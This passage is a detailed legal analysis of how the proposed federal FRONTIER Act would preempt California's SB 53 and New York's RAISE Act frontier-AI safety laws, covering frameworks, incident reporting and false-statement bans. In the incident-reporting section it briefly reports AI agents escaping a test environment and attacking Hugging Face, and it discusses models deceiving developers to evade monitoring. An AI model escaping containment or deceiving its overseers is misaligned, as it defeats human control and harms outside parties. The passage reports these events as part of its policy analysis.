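|---|---|---|---|
| Added after enactment | Survive | Barred | Barred |
| Additional to the federal duties | Survive only where they duplicate a federal duty | Barred | Barred except for duplicates |
| Nothing | Barred in the covered areas | Barred | Barred |

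The most ordinary meaning of "new" is the time-based one. If a landlord promises no new fees, tenants still expect to pay the old ones. On this reading, section 9 blocks later duties but leaves the existing acts enforceable in their current form. New York's Department of Financial Services could not use its rulemaking power to add publication duties, because the duties would be new even though the power already exists.

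The main textual argument against reading the ban as a freeze on new laws only is the word "enforce". "Adopt" alone would be nearly enough to stop new laws. Preemption clauses commonly pair such verbs to reach laws already on the books, as the Airline Deregulation Act does with "enact or enforce". Under a freeze, "enforce" would only stop a state from applying a law it had passed in defiance of the ban.

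A freeze would also have the odd result of letting California, New York and Illinois keep laws that the other 47 states could never copy. Congress has created such arrangements before, but usually explicitly. The Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998 barred state taxes on internet access but spared those imposed and enforced before 1 October 1998, whereas Section 9 contains no such date.

Medical-device law offers a respectable model for reading "new" as "additional to the federal duties." It preempts state requirements "different from, or in addition to" federal ones, and in *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996) the Supreme Court let states enforce duties that matched the federal requirements. But section 9 does not use that phrase, and this reading would have the perverse result that California could still require a framework from companies that already owe one under federal law, but not from companies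 with no such federal duty.

If "new" has no effect, the two acts fall in the covered areas, as the sponsors wanted. But courts try to give every word some effect, so the federal government or a developer would need to propose a meaning for it. The most plausible one is that "new" excludes laws that merely restate existing duties, such as a statute confirming that fraud law applies to AI companies. That is possible, but the exception for generally applicable laws already exempts many of those laws.

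#### The sponsors' statements

The sponsors left little doubt that they meant to preempt SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. The summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names all three as the clause's targets and describes section 9 as matching preemption to "the governance functions the Act occupies", which is the vocabulary of field preemption. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Jay Obernolte's office, describes the goal as a uniform national standard "to prevent a patchwork of state regulations". A standard that left three state regimes in place would not be uniform, although "prevent" is also consistent with a freeze on new state laws.

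These statements would carry limited weight in court. In *NLRB v. SW General* (2017), the Supreme Court ranked floor statements by individual legislators "among the least illuminating forms of legislative history", and a summary on a member's website carries less weight than a floor speech. Committee reports usually count for more, but no committee had reported the bill. Congress has also named state laws in statutes before. The Fair Credit Reporting Act exempts particular sections of Massachusetts and California law from one of its preemption clauses, and the sponsors could have removed doubt about SB 53 by naming it in section 9.

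On the text alone, California would have a strong argument that SB 53 survives, probably slightly stronger than its opponent's. The timing of the federal duties also helps California, because a freeze would keep the state acts in force until those duties began. A judge who applied the presumption against preemption would have another reason to let the acts stand. Congress could remove the uncertainty by deleting "new", which would displace the acts in the covered areas, or by adding "after the date of enactment", which would preserve them.

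### Companies that no framework duty would reach

If "new" doesn't save SB 53, the ban and the federal replacement cover different companies. The ban covers developers of any size. The federal duty to publish a framework covers only a "large frontier developer", which must meet two tests over the preceding 36 months, counting its affiliates:

- more than $50 million in gross revenue;
- at least $1 billion in "AI-related development expenditures", which include training, security and evaluation.

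Take a software company that has trained one frontier model. It earns $600 million a year, so its revenue over 36 months is about $1.8 billion, and it has spent $400 million on AI development over the same period. California and New York treat it as large because it earned more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. It passes the federal revenue test 36 times over, but its spending is $600 million short. It therefore owes no federal framework, no annual audit and no summaries of internal-use risk, while section 9 stops California from making it publish a framework. (If it spent $400 million every year, the total would be $1.2 billion and it would qualify.)

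The company would still have to give the federal government a transparency report and incident reports, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. But the transparency report would contain little about catastrophic risk, because it must describe each risk assessment carried out under "the frontier AI framework at issue", and a company with no framework would have none to describe.

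The federal thresholds also catch companies that the state acts miss.

| Company | Annual revenue | AI spending over 36 months | Large under the state acts? | Large under the FRONTIER Act? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software company with one frontier model | $600 million | $400 million | Yes | No |
| Well-funded start-up | $100 million | $3 billion | No | Yes |
| Laboratory with nothing on sale | $0 | $3 billion | No | No |

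The choice of threshold makes no difference for the biggest developers. The start-up spends over seven times as much on AI as the software company, which arguably makes it more dangerous, so the federal test may well pick better targets overall. The gap exists only because the ban does not use the same test.

The gap can grow, but only a new statute could shrink it. The bill lets a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending by regulation, but not lower them. If training gets cheaper, more companies will be able to build a frontier model for well under $1 billion.

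The bill's definition of "affiliate" may leave another gap. It covers entities that control one another "through an intermediary", whereas SB 53 also covers direct control. Under a literal reading, a laboratory owned directly by a rich corporation would not count its parent's revenue or spending. This looks like a drafting error, and a court might not apply it literally.

### The year before federal frameworks fall due

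Section 9 has no effective date. Under *Gozlon-Peretz v. United States* (1991), a federal law takes effect on the day of enactment unless Congress clearly directs otherwise, so the ban would start at once. Most of the duties meant to replace state law would start later. Suppose the president signed the July text on 1 March 2027:

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 March 2027 | The ban on state duties starts; developers owe federal transparency reports at each release |
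| 28 August 2027 | Deadline for regulations on what frameworks must contain and for opening the federal reporting channels |
| 1 March 2028 | Large developers must publish frameworks, obtain a first compliance audit and register |
| One year after the first verifier gets a licence | Very large developers must hire a licensed verifier |

For a year, then, no government could make a developer publish a framework or explain why it had loosened one. The leading developers would probably keep their frameworks online, but they could change them without announcing it. The wait for audits could be longer. The bill sets a 180-day deadline for the regulations on licensing verifiers but no date by which the department must license any, so developers' duty to hire a verifier might never begin.

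People on different sides of the debate anticipated this problem. In June, before the bill existed, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warned against enacting preemption before the evaluation methods and certified assessors meant to follow it were in place. The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute, which promotes outside auditing, praised the bill in July but asked Congress not to preempt state laws "until their federal replacements are ready", according to Lori Trahan's office. Congress could delay preemption by adding one sentence that makes section 9 take effect on the day frameworks are due.

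Section 9 has no expiry date either, so the ban would last until Congress repealed it. Keith reported that Doug Fiefia criticised the proposed "Frontier AI Act" for a three-year preemption, saying "Three years is a lifetime in AI." That term comes from the June draft, and his objection applies more strongly to the July bill's indefinite ban.

The forum post *Congress moves at tech pace* warns that if a court struck down the federal transparency duties under the First Amendment, nothing in the bill would end the ban on state ones. The post blames the lack of "severability language", but an ordinary severability clause would make the problem worse, because under it courts would keep the rest of the statute when one part falls. The bill would need a clause ending the ban if the federal duties were struck down. Without one, a court would ask whether Congress would have wanted the ban on its own.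 In *Murphy v. NCAA*, the Supreme Court decided that Congress would not have wanted the remaining parts of the sports-betting law on their own and struck down the whole statute. California could make the same argument, citing the sponsors' description of preemption as matched to federal functions, but courts usually start by presuming that the rest of a law stands.

### Trahan's floor

Trahan's outline of 19 November 2026 would replace this ban with "floor preemption", but accounts of its scope differ. Broadband Breakfast reported that state laws "more protective than the bill" would survive, while the Politico report that Lau and colleagues cite said the new version would preempt only "less stringent" laws. New York's 72-hour deadline for incident reports matches the July bill's, so it would survive if the bill preempts only weaker duties and fall if only stronger ones survive.

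A federal floor, which would let states impose more protective duties, would fix much of what is wrong with the July text. The software company would owe California a framework, because some duty is more protective than none. For the same reason, the state acts would stay in force during the first year. After that, their survival would depend on how a court compared them with the federal rules, and the result differs by duty. The table uses the July text because the revised one is not public.

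| Subject | FRONTIER Act, July text | SB 53 | RAISE Act | More protective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content of the framework | Nine subjects, plus federal minimum requirements | Ten subjects | Ten subjects, "in detail" | Unclear |
| Material change to the framework | Reasons within 30 days; no fixed deadline for the new text | Reasons and new text within 30 days | Same as SB 53 | State acts |
| Unredacted documents | Developer sends a copy to Commerce | Developer keeps them | Developer keeps them | Federal |
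| Outside audits | Yearly; reports from a licensed verifier at least every six months for very large developers | None | None | Federal |
| Deadline for incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | Federal over SB 53; equal to RAISE |
| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation per day | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | Federal |
| Whistleblower protection | None | Yes | None | SB 53 |

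The state laws require a developer's framework to cover the mitigations the developer applies and the risks from its own use of its models. The federal bill's list of framework contents has no separate item for either, though it does cover the decision whether to use a model internally. The bill compensates by having the Under Secretary write minimum requirements, which could be demanding or nearly empty. Nobody could say whether the federal or state framework rules were stricter until those regulations existed, and the answer could change whenever the Under Secretary revised them.

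The result also depends on whether a court compares whole laws or single duties. If it compared whole laws, it would probably find the July text stronger than SB 53 because the July text has audits and larger penalties, and California would lose its framework duty even for companies that have no federal one. If it compared single duties, California would keep its rule on publishing changes and lose its 15-day deadline. The second method protects the public better because it keeps the stronger version of each rule, but it leaves companies with a mixture of state and federal rules, which industry wants to avoid. A floor would not provide "a harmonized national approach", and according to Keith, Matt Schruers, the president of CCIA, said at the December panel that the real question was whether there was one.

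Older federal laws that set minimum standards offer two ways to settle such disputes. Federal financial-privacy law lets states give consumers greater protection, and a federal agency, now the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, decides what counts as greater. Health-privacy rules instead define when a state law is "more stringent", for example when it gives patients greater access to their own records. The second approach seems safer for California and New York because the Commerce Department would probably make any agency decision under the FRONTIER Act, and Executive Order 14365 had already told it to list onerous state AI laws.

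## Whether state incident-reporting duties could continue

SB 53 and the RAISE Act require frontier developers to tell the state about critical safety incidents. Large developers must also send regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally. Both kinds of report are confidential, so the House moratorium might not have covered them. The FRONTIER Act, however, would bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on incident reporting. Its federal replacement is stricter about stolen model weights. A developer that discovers a theft would have to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours, whereas neither state act requires a report unless the theft leads to death or injury.

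### What counts as a critical safety incident

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) and the New York State Legislature's *A. 9449*, the Assembly bill for the 2026 amendment, list the same four kinds of incident. The FRONTIER Act lists the same four but drops the injury condition from two.

| Event | SB 53 and RAISE Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Someone gains unauthorised access to model weights, alters them or takes them | Only if this "results in death or bodily injury" | Always |
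| A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm | Always | Always |
| The developer loses control of a frontier model | Only if this causes death or bodily injury | Always |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring | If this shows materially increased catastrophic risk and did not happen in a test designed to elicit deception | Same |

SB 53's injury condition excludes many incidents. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported that SB 53 did not cover the attack and that Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, called this a mistake. The loss of control did not count because nobody was hurt, and the deception category requires a model to deceive its own developer. Under the federal wording,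 the attack would probably qualify as a loss of control, although the bill doesn't define that phrase.

SB 53's whistleblower chapter defines "critical safety incident" slightly more broadly than the reporting provisions do, so a theft of model weights also counts if it causes property damage. But that definition only helps determine which employees the chapter protects and does not add to what a company must report.

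### Deadlines, recipients and confidentiality

California gives a developer 15 days from "discovering" an incident to report it to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) through an online portal described in Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. New York gives 72 hours to report to DIGIT. The New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026) starts the 72 hours when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. A company therefore cannot gain time in New York by delaying its formal conclusion, while California's word "discovering" leaves more room to do so.

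Both acts shorten the reporting deadline to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. These urgent reports go to an appropriate authority, such as the police or a public safety agency, which may not be the state office that handles ordinary reports.

The ordinary report is short and includes the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. The developer may amend it later. New York can require more by regulation, and Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1429* (2026) shows that the legislature had "post-critical safety incident information" in mind. Members of the public can also report incidents to either office.

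Incident reports are exempt from both states' public-records laws, but officials can share them within government. California may send them to the Legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. New York may send them to any other governmental entity and must consider sending them to its attorney general. The public receives only anonymised annual totals.

The internal-use summaries, normally quarterly, must cover "any assessment" of catastrophic risk. The word "any" means the company must summarise the assessments it has made, but this duty does not itself require it to make one. The safety framework partly fills this gap. It must describe how the company assesses risks from internal use, and a company that promises quarterly assessments in its framework has to carry them out.

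### Whether a confidential report regulates a model

Incident-reporting duties are easier to defend than publication duties as falling outside the House moratorium's phrase "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models. An incident report goes to a government office after an event and doesn't change the model, whereas a transparency report is released with a product and customers can read it. Similarly, many states require doctors to report gunshot wounds to the police, and hardly anyone would call that gun regulation.

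The comparison to doctors reporting gunshot wounds is limited because doctors don't make the guns. A rule that a carmaker must report crashes caused by its brakes looks more like part of a system for regulating cars, even if the rule doesn't require any change to the brakes. The findings in both acts also suggest that incident reporting is part of regulating AI models. New York's legislature wrote that timely reporting lets the government "monitor effectively" when dangerous capabilities emerge, so the reports are meant for monitoring models.

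The moratorium's exceptions also suggest that it covered state reporting duties. One exception protected laws that streamline "reporting" procedures to make AI easier to adopt, which would have been unnecessary if the ban did not cover reporting. As with the word "documentation", though, the drafters may have included this exception only as a precaution.

If a court found that the reporting duties regulate models, they would probably have fallen outside the exceptions for the same reason as the publication duties, since their main purpose is not to speed up the adoption of AI. On the more generous reading, the result depends on the list of forbidden requirements. An incident report describes an event, not a system, so it fits poorly under "documentation" but easily under "other requirement". The remaining defence is that only "substantive" requirements count and that a four-item form is clerical.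 This argument is plausible for the form but less so for the internal-use summaries, which have to convey what the company found out about its own models.

### The precedent of *Gobeille v. Liberty Mutual*

The closest Supreme Court case is *Gobeille v. Liberty Mutual* (2016), which also concerned a state law requiring reports to a state office. Vermont required insurers and other payers to submit their records to a state database of health-care claims. Liberty Mutual ran its own health plan for more than 80,000 people across the country, 137 of them in Vermont. When the state subpoenaed the records from the plan's administrator, Liberty Mutual told the administrator not to comply and sued.

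The Court held, six to two, that ERISA, the workplace-benefits law, preempted Vermont's law as applied to the plan. ERISA displaces state laws that "relate to" such plans, and it has its own system for reporting to the Labor Department. The majority considered reporting and record-keeping central to that system. It reasoned that different states' rules, "or even parallel" ones, could waste money and expose plans to liability in many places. Liberty Mutual did not have to prove that Vermont's rule had cost it anything, and the state's public-health purpose did not exempt the law from preemption. In dissent, Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg thought the state was asking for data that plans already generated, for a purpose different from ERISA's.

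*Gobeille* would have been a weak precedent for applying the moratorium to state reporting duties. The moratorium used the narrower verb "regulating". A company could still have argued that Congress wanted to spare it 50 sets of rules, but the *Gobeille* majority relied on a federal regime that already required reports. The moratorium created no such regime, so blocking the state duties would have left nobody collecting reports.

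The FRONTIER Act is much closer to ERISA because it sets up federal reporting of the same incidents. Its text makes plain that the ban covers state reporting, so *Gobeille* matters mainly for whether state duties that duplicate the federal one could continue. Duplicates would survive if "new" in the bill means additional to the federal duties. A developer would cite *Gobeille* to argue that duplicates are a burden too. The states could answer that ERISA's clause has no word like "new", and that the Court has let states enforce duties matching federal ones where the statute's wording allowed it, as with medical devices.

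Vermont wanted routine data on every claim, while a developer might go years without an incident. That difference probably wouldn't change the result, because the *Gobeille* majority didn't ask how heavy the burden was. The 24-hour warning is easier to distinguish, because Vermont collected data for research, whereas a state that learns of an imminent danger to life may have to send an ambulance or evacuate a building. But a court faced with an express ban would look to the ban's wording before weighing the state's reasons.

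### The FRONTIER Act's ban and the federal duty

Section 9(a)(3) of the FRONTIER Act covers a developer's reports "to any State, agency, regulator, or other governmental entity" about safety or security incidents. Its examples closely match the state definitions: access to or theft of model weights, loss of control over a deployed model, use of a model to cause catastrophic harm, and "material failure of a safety mitigation", which would include most cases of a model deceiving its developer. Because the word "including" introduces these examples, the section also covers loss of control before deployment. It covers the 24-hour warning as well, because a police department is a governmental entity.

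The states would have difficulty arguing that a short confidential form is not a "substantive" obligation under this bill. Incident reporting is one of only three subjects the bill covers, and the paragraph on it would have no effect if reporting duties were too minor to count. The states' stronger argument again rests on the word "new".

The internal-use summaries do not fit this paragraph because a risk assessment is not an incident or an event. The paragraph on disclosure probably covers them.

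The ban applies only to reports "by a developer". California and New York could keep their portals open for the public and for companies that report voluntarily.

In place of the state duties, developers would report to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe that an incident had occurred, which is nearly New York's wording. They would tell a law enforcement agency with jurisdiction within 24 hours of discovering an incident that poses an imminent risk to life. Large developers would send Commerce their internal-use summaries at least every three months, or on another schedule the department agreed to.

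The federal duty is more protective than either state's because it has no injury condition. New York's duty has the same deadline as the federal one but covers fewer incidents, so it could count as weaker under the floor that Representative Trahan has proposed. The June draft of the Great American AI Act had already dropped the injury condition but, as the Future of Privacy Forum noted, left out deception by models, which the July bill restored.

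States could still receive the information. A state attorney general may opt in to copies of incident reports and internal-use summaries. There are some practical problems with this:

- The right to opt in operates "pursuant to" regulations that the bill allows but does not require Commerce to write, and sets no deadline for.
- The copies go to the attorney general. In California the Office of Emergency Services, which would respond to a disaster, would depend on the attorney general to pass them on.
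- California's public-records exemption covers reports "submitted to the Office of Emergency Services", and New York's is similar. Neither clearly covers a federal report held by an attorney general, so the states would have to rely on other exemptions or amend their laws.

The ban would also stop the states from fixing their definitions. After the summer's attacks, OpenAI asked California to require developers to monitor models in training or evaluation for conduct that could breach another organisation's security, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. Section 9(a)(3) would not cover that requirement, because it is a duty to monitor rather than to report. A matching duty to report what the monitoring found would be new on any reading that gives "new" effect, unless it only repeated the federal duty. If "new" means "added after enactment",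 California would keep a reporting rule that did not cover the Hugging Face attack and lose the power to correct it.

### State acceptance of federal reports

Both legislatures anticipated a federal reporting rule. Each state office may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document if its incident-reporting standards are "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" the state's and it is meant to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk. The federal standard does not have to require any report to the state. A developer that declares it will follow the federal standard complies with the state's incident-reporting rules by following it. If the federal standard becomes too weak, the office must withdraw the designation.

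The FRONTIER Act's reporting rules would probably qualify in both states. Its general deadline is shorter than California's and equal to New York's, and its definition of an incident is broader. Its 24-hour rule is slightly narrower because only law enforcement can receive the warning, but it seems close enough to count as substantially equivalent.

Designation would remove most of the duplicate paperwork and make it harder for a company to argue that state reporting obstructs a federal system or imposes an undue burden. A developer using the federal route in New York must send DIGIT copies of its federal incident reports when it files them, but California requires no copy. California officials could therefore lose their own notice of an incident unless the attorney general had opted in. Designation would not cover the internal-use summaries in either state, so large developers would still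 have to submit them separately.

If section 9 expressly preempted the state reporting duties, a state could not preserve them by accepting federal reports, because there would be no state duty left to satisfy. Acceptance matters if the duties survive, whether because of the word "new", because Congress enacts a floor, or because a federal agency issues a standard with no preemptive force.

Letting developers report to Commerce instead of the state also creates a legal risk for the states. A developer that chooses the federal route and misses the federal deadline violates state law, and a large developer could owe a state penalty as well as a federal one. In *Buckman v. Plaintiffs' Legal Committee* (2001), the Supreme Court held that federal law preempted state claims based on fraud against the Food and Drug Administration, because policing such fraud was the federal agency's job. A developer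 could make a similar argument against state penalties for late reports to Commerce. The states would answer that the company chose the federal route and could have reported to the state instead.

### A theft of model weights

Suppose a large frontier developer covered by both acts discovers on day 0 that an intruder has copied the weights of one of its frontier models. Nobody has been hurt. On day 40, criminals use the stolen model to attack a hospital's computers and a patient dies. On day 45, investigators tell the developer that its model was involved and that more attacks are likely.

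The table assumes that the federal reporting channel is open, that section 9 displaces the state duties, and that a court would have read the moratorium as covering reporting.

| Day | State law alone | FRONTIER Act | Bare moratorium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Theft discovered; no report due | 72-hour deadline starts | No report due |
| 3 | Nothing due | Report due to Commerce; copies to attorneys general who opted in | Nothing due |
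| 45 | Theft has now arguably resulted in death; state deadlines start | Developer should amend its report | Nothing due |
| 46 | Warning due to an appropriate authority | Warning due to law enforcement | Nothing due |
| 48 | Report due in New York | Nothing further | Nothing due |
| 60 | Report due in California | Nothing further | Nothing due |

Under state law alone, officials would have no right to hear about the theft for more than six weeks, during which a warning might have helped hospitals prepare. An employee could tell California's attorney general sooner under SB 53's whistleblower rules if they reasonably believed the theft created a catastrophic danger.

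Even the day 45 entry could be disputed, because the theft led to the death only through someone else's crime. In *Burrage v. United States* (2014), a drug overdose case, the Supreme Court read "results from" to require that the death would not have happened without the drug. State courts would not have to follow that reading of a federal criminal statute. If they did, the developer could argue that it owed no ordinary report because the criminals would have managed the same attack with another model.

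The federal and state penalties also differ. If the developer reported to Commerce on day 13 instead of day 3, it could owe up to $10 million, because each day of delay is a separate violation. A late report to the states after the death would expose it to a single penalty of up to $1 million in each state, assuming a first violation in New York.

The result depends heavily on the assumptions. If the word "new" preserves existing state duties, the developer owes the federal report on day 3 and the state reports on days 48 and 60, unless the states have agreed to accept the federal one. If the theft happens soon after enactment, the federal report may be impossible to file, because Commerce has 180 days to open the reporting channel. The ban on state duties would already be in force, so on the sponsors' reading only the 24-hour warning to law enforcement would remain, and the theft alone might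 not trigger it. If a court had decided that a confidential report does not regulate a model, the moratorium column would match the state column.

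## Generally applicable law and the bans on false safety statements

Most of the federal proposals would let states keep their generally applicable laws, meaning those that apply to AI and everything else alike. Taken as a whole, neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act qualifies, because both apply only to companies that train frontier models. Their bans on false statements about catastrophic risk are a closer case, since ordinary consumer-protection law already forbids companies from deceiving the public. If a federal statute displaced the two bans, consumer-protection law would still cover many of the same false statements, but it would do much less about a company that publishes nothing.

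### What the texts count as generally applicable

The House moratorium let a state keep a substantive requirement on AI if it came from a generally applicable law that imposed it "in the same manner on models and systems" other than AI that "provide comparable functions", according to the text in Goodwin's *House Passes 10-Year Federal Moratorium on State AI Regulation* (2025). *Guide to Congress’ proposed 10-year moratorium on state AI laws* reproduces the same condition.

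A state law on tenant screening would meet this condition if it treated a landlord's paper scorecard and an AI scoring tool alike. But it can be difficult to find a non-AI system for the comparison, because the moratorium's definition of an automated decision system would cover a scoring formula in a spreadsheet.

IAPP read the exception as sparing any "technology neutral law" that treats a harm the same way whether or not AI was involved. *Bipartisan coalition of state AGs oppose federal effort* (2025) cited deceptive-practices statutes as an example of neutral laws that the moratorium did not appear to reach.

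Section 9(c)(1) of the FRONTIER Act's July 2026 text uses a different test, preserving generally applicable laws, regulations, orders and other requirements "that do not target artificial intelligence developers". A court would ask whom the state law targets, without looking for a comparable non-AI system. A state ban on AI systems posing as doctors, whoever runs them, would fail the House test because it singles out AI, but it might survive under the FRONTIER Act because it doesn't single out developers.

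| Text | Exception for general laws | The two acts as wholes | Their bans on false statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| House moratorium | Must apply "in the same manner" to comparable non-AI systems | Outside | Outside, but they may not "regulate" models at all |
| Senate compromise | Lists "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" as an example | Outside | Arguable |
| Great American AI Act draft | Laws of general applicability | Outside | Outside, but few of the statements they cover are about development alone |
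| FRONTIER Act | Must "not target" AI developers | Outside | Outside |

Senator Blackburn's 2026 draft has an exception for generally applicable law, but it contains no ban on state AI laws for the exception to limit. Executive Order 14365 needs no such exception because it is directed only at state AI laws.

The Senate compromise gives the false-statement bans their best chance of qualifying as generally applicable. California could argue that the compromise's list of examples widened the category of general laws to include any deception statute, even one written for a single industry. That argument is stronger because Blackburn wanted the list to protect Tennessee's ELVIS Act. The bans would also have had to meet the compromise's burden test, but a duty not to mislead people is hard to call an undue burden.

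### Why the acts fail as wholes

Both acts impose duties only on frontier developers, and a company becomes one only by training a large AI model. Both legislatures also wrote in their findings that they were responding to risks from advanced AI. In its summary of the FRONTIER Act, Rep. Lori Trahan's office names SB 53 and the RAISE Act as targets of preemption in the same paragraph where it promises to preserve generally applicable laws, so the sponsors plainly did not think the exception covered the two acts.

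The best argument that the acts are generally applicable is that they regulate an activity and apply to anyone who engages in it. New York defines a "person" to include individuals, companies and almost any other nongovernmental body. A carmaker or hedge fund that trained a model above the 10^26 threshold would have the same duties as an AI laboratory. Ordinary general laws, such as employment rules that exempt small firms, have thresholds too. Charlie Bullock found little agreement among experts about what "generally applicable" means.

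This argument is too broad. Anyone can build an AI system, so it would make almost every state AI law generally applicable, and the exception would leave the ban with almost no effect. The argument is even weaker against the FRONTIER Act, where the words "do not target" rule out a law that defines who it covers by the AI models they train.

Neutral wording probably wouldn't protect a state law from preemption either. Under the Federal Arbitration Act, states may apply their general contract rules to arbitration agreements but may not single them out. Kentucky's highest court had held that a person acting under a power of attorney could not sign away the right to a jury trial unless the document expressly allowed it. In *Kindred Nursing Centers v. Clark* (2017), the US Supreme Court rejected that rule because it singled out contracts with the defining features of arbitration agreements. A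 California law covering "any company that uses more than 10^26 computing operations to make a product" would be open to the same objection.

### What the false-statement provisions forbid

Section 22757.12(e) of SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), prohibits any frontier developer from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about the catastrophic risk its models pose or how it manages that risk. It also prohibits a large frontier developer from misleading people about whether it has implemented its framework and is following it. Neither ban applies to a statement that "was made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances".

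New York's section 1421(4) has the same two bans and the same exception, in the Assembly print of the 2026 amendment published by the New York State Senate. A statement must meet both parts of the exception, so an executive who honestly but carelessly claims a model is safe does not qualify.

Both legislatures revised their original wording. According to the California State Assembly analysis, lawmakers added the good-faith exception to SB 53 by amendment. New York's 2025 version, as summarised by National Law Review, prohibited "knowingly" false or materially misleading statements "or omissions" in documents produced under the act. The 2026 version does not require knowledge or cover omissions. It is also no longer limited to those documents, so it applies to statements in a blog post or an interview as well as a transparency report.

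A developer can violate either act even if no customer heard the statement and nobody lost money.

### Ordinary deception law or a rule for AI

Two Supreme Court cases about cigarettes support the view that the bans restate ordinary deception law. Since 1969, federal law has barred states from imposing any "requirement or prohibition based on smoking and health" on the advertising of properly labelled cigarettes. *Cipollone v. Liggett* (1992) was a suit against tobacco companies over a smoker's lung cancer. The leading opinion held that the federal law blocked the claim that the companies' advertisements should have carried stronger warnings, but not the claim that the companies had lied. The second claim rested on a general "duty not to deceive", which is not based on smoking and health even when the lie is about them.

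Smokers in Maine relied on that reasoning in *Altria v. Good* (2008). They sued under Maine's general statute on unfair trade practices, arguing that the company had deceived them by marketing cigarettes as "light" when it knew that smokers would inhale as much tar and nicotine as from regular ones. The Court let the case proceed by five votes to four.

On this view, the two AI acts apply an existing duty to AI, since a company that misleads its customers about a product's safety is already breaking the law in California and New York. SB 53 is more lenient than California's general statute in one respect, because it excuses reasonable mistakes, while a company can violate the general statute by mistake.

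*Altria* also contains the best argument on the other side. The Court stressed that Maine's statute mentioned neither smoking nor health, and contrasted it with the rules in *Lorillard v. Reilly* (2001). In that case, the Court held that federal law preempted the Massachusetts attorney general's restrictions on cigarette advertising near schools and playgrounds, even though he had issued them under his consumer-protection powers. SB 53's bans mention frontier developers, catastrophic risk and safety frameworks, so their wording is much closer to the product-specific Massachusetts rules than to Maine's statute.

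California could reply that the Massachusetts rules also restricted truthful advertising, whereas SB 53 bans only false statements. That difference might have saved SB 53's bans under a clause worded like the cigarette law. But the exception in section 9(c)(1) of the FRONTIER Act depends on whether the law targets AI developers, and a ban addressed to "a frontier developer" does. The exception therefore doesn't cover the two provisions.

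The false-statement provisions could still survive if the main preemption clause does not reach them. The FRONTIER Act bars "new substantive obligations" with respect to a developer's disclosure of information about catastrophic risk. A duty not to lie in a disclosure doesn't require anyone to disclose anything, but it is hard to argue that the duty is unrelated to disclosure. The word "new" helps the states more. If it means that the clause doesn't cover laws that only restate existing duties, the false-statement provisions are the most likely in either state act to escape it, at least for statements made to customers. Deception law barely covers testimony to a legislature, so the duty would be new there on that reading. Both state acts also describe their duties as "cumulative" with those under other laws, which a developer could cite as evidence that the legislatures thought they were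 adding to existing law.

Under the House moratorium, California and New York would have had a good argument that their bans on false safety statements do not "regulate" AI models, because a developer can obey the bans without changing a model or writing a document. If a court had rejected that argument, the exception for generally applicable laws would not have saved the bans.

#### The consumer-protection exception

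Section 9(c)(2) of the FRONTIER Act does not fit these provisions, even though it mentions consumer protection. It lets states regulate "the use or deployment of AI systems by deployers or users", including through consumer-protection, civil rights and privacy laws, but only if the state imposes no "substantive obligations" on developers concerning a model's development, training, evaluation or release. The bans apply to companies because they have trained a model, so they are not rules for deployers or users.

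The line between regulating development and regulating deployment is harder to draw for a company that does both. OpenAI trains models and also runs ChatGPT, and the bill's definition of a developer leaves out only companies that are "solely" deployers. If California instead prohibited anyone who offers an AI service from misleading customers about its safety, the law would apply to OpenAI and to a small company reselling another firm's model, and it would probably qualify as regulation of deployment. OpenAI could still object if the state used the law to punish a false claim about a test carried out before release, since the claim concerns evaluation. The state would answer that the law doesn't require any test. Broadband Breakfast asked whether the exceptions for privacy and civil rights law would hold if courts read "developer" broadly, and the same doubt applies to a law against misleading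 safety claims.

#### The federal ban on false statements

The FRONTIER Act's own ban, in section 4(e), is much narrower. It covers only the transparency report, and a developer violates it only by "knowingly" making an inaccurate statement or conveying a false impression. It would not cover a false claim made in a safety framework or a press conference.

The state provisions would have a strong case for survival under the floor that Representative Trahan proposed in November. They cover more statements and don't require proof that the developer knew the truth, so a court comparing only this duty would almost certainly find the state version more protective.

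### What ordinary deception law would still reach

If a federal statute displaced both bans, three general laws would matter most. Publishing a framework would then be either voluntary or federally required, and these laws can apply to false statements in the framework in either case.

California's Unfair Competition Law prohibits any "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practice. A practice is fraudulent if it is likely to deceive the public, even if the company did not intend to deceive. The law can apply to statements outside ordinary advertising. In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), a California resident claimed that Nike had lied in press releases, and in letters to newspapers and universities, about working conditions at its suppliers' factories. Nike argued that it was taking part in a public debate. California's Supreme Court ruled 4–3 that the statements were commercial speech, because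 a company was making factual claims about its own operations to an audience that included its customers. The case settled, so no court decided whether the statements were false.

A safety framework looks a lot like Nike's letters. It consists largely of factual claims about how a company runs its business, and it can reassure customers as well as regulators.

New York's General Business Law section 349 prohibits "deceptive acts or practices" in business. The conduct must be consumer-oriented, meaning it affects consumers generally and not only the parties to a private deal. That seems easy to show for a safety claim on a chatbot's sign-up page, but it is less clear for a claim deep in a technical document that few customers open.

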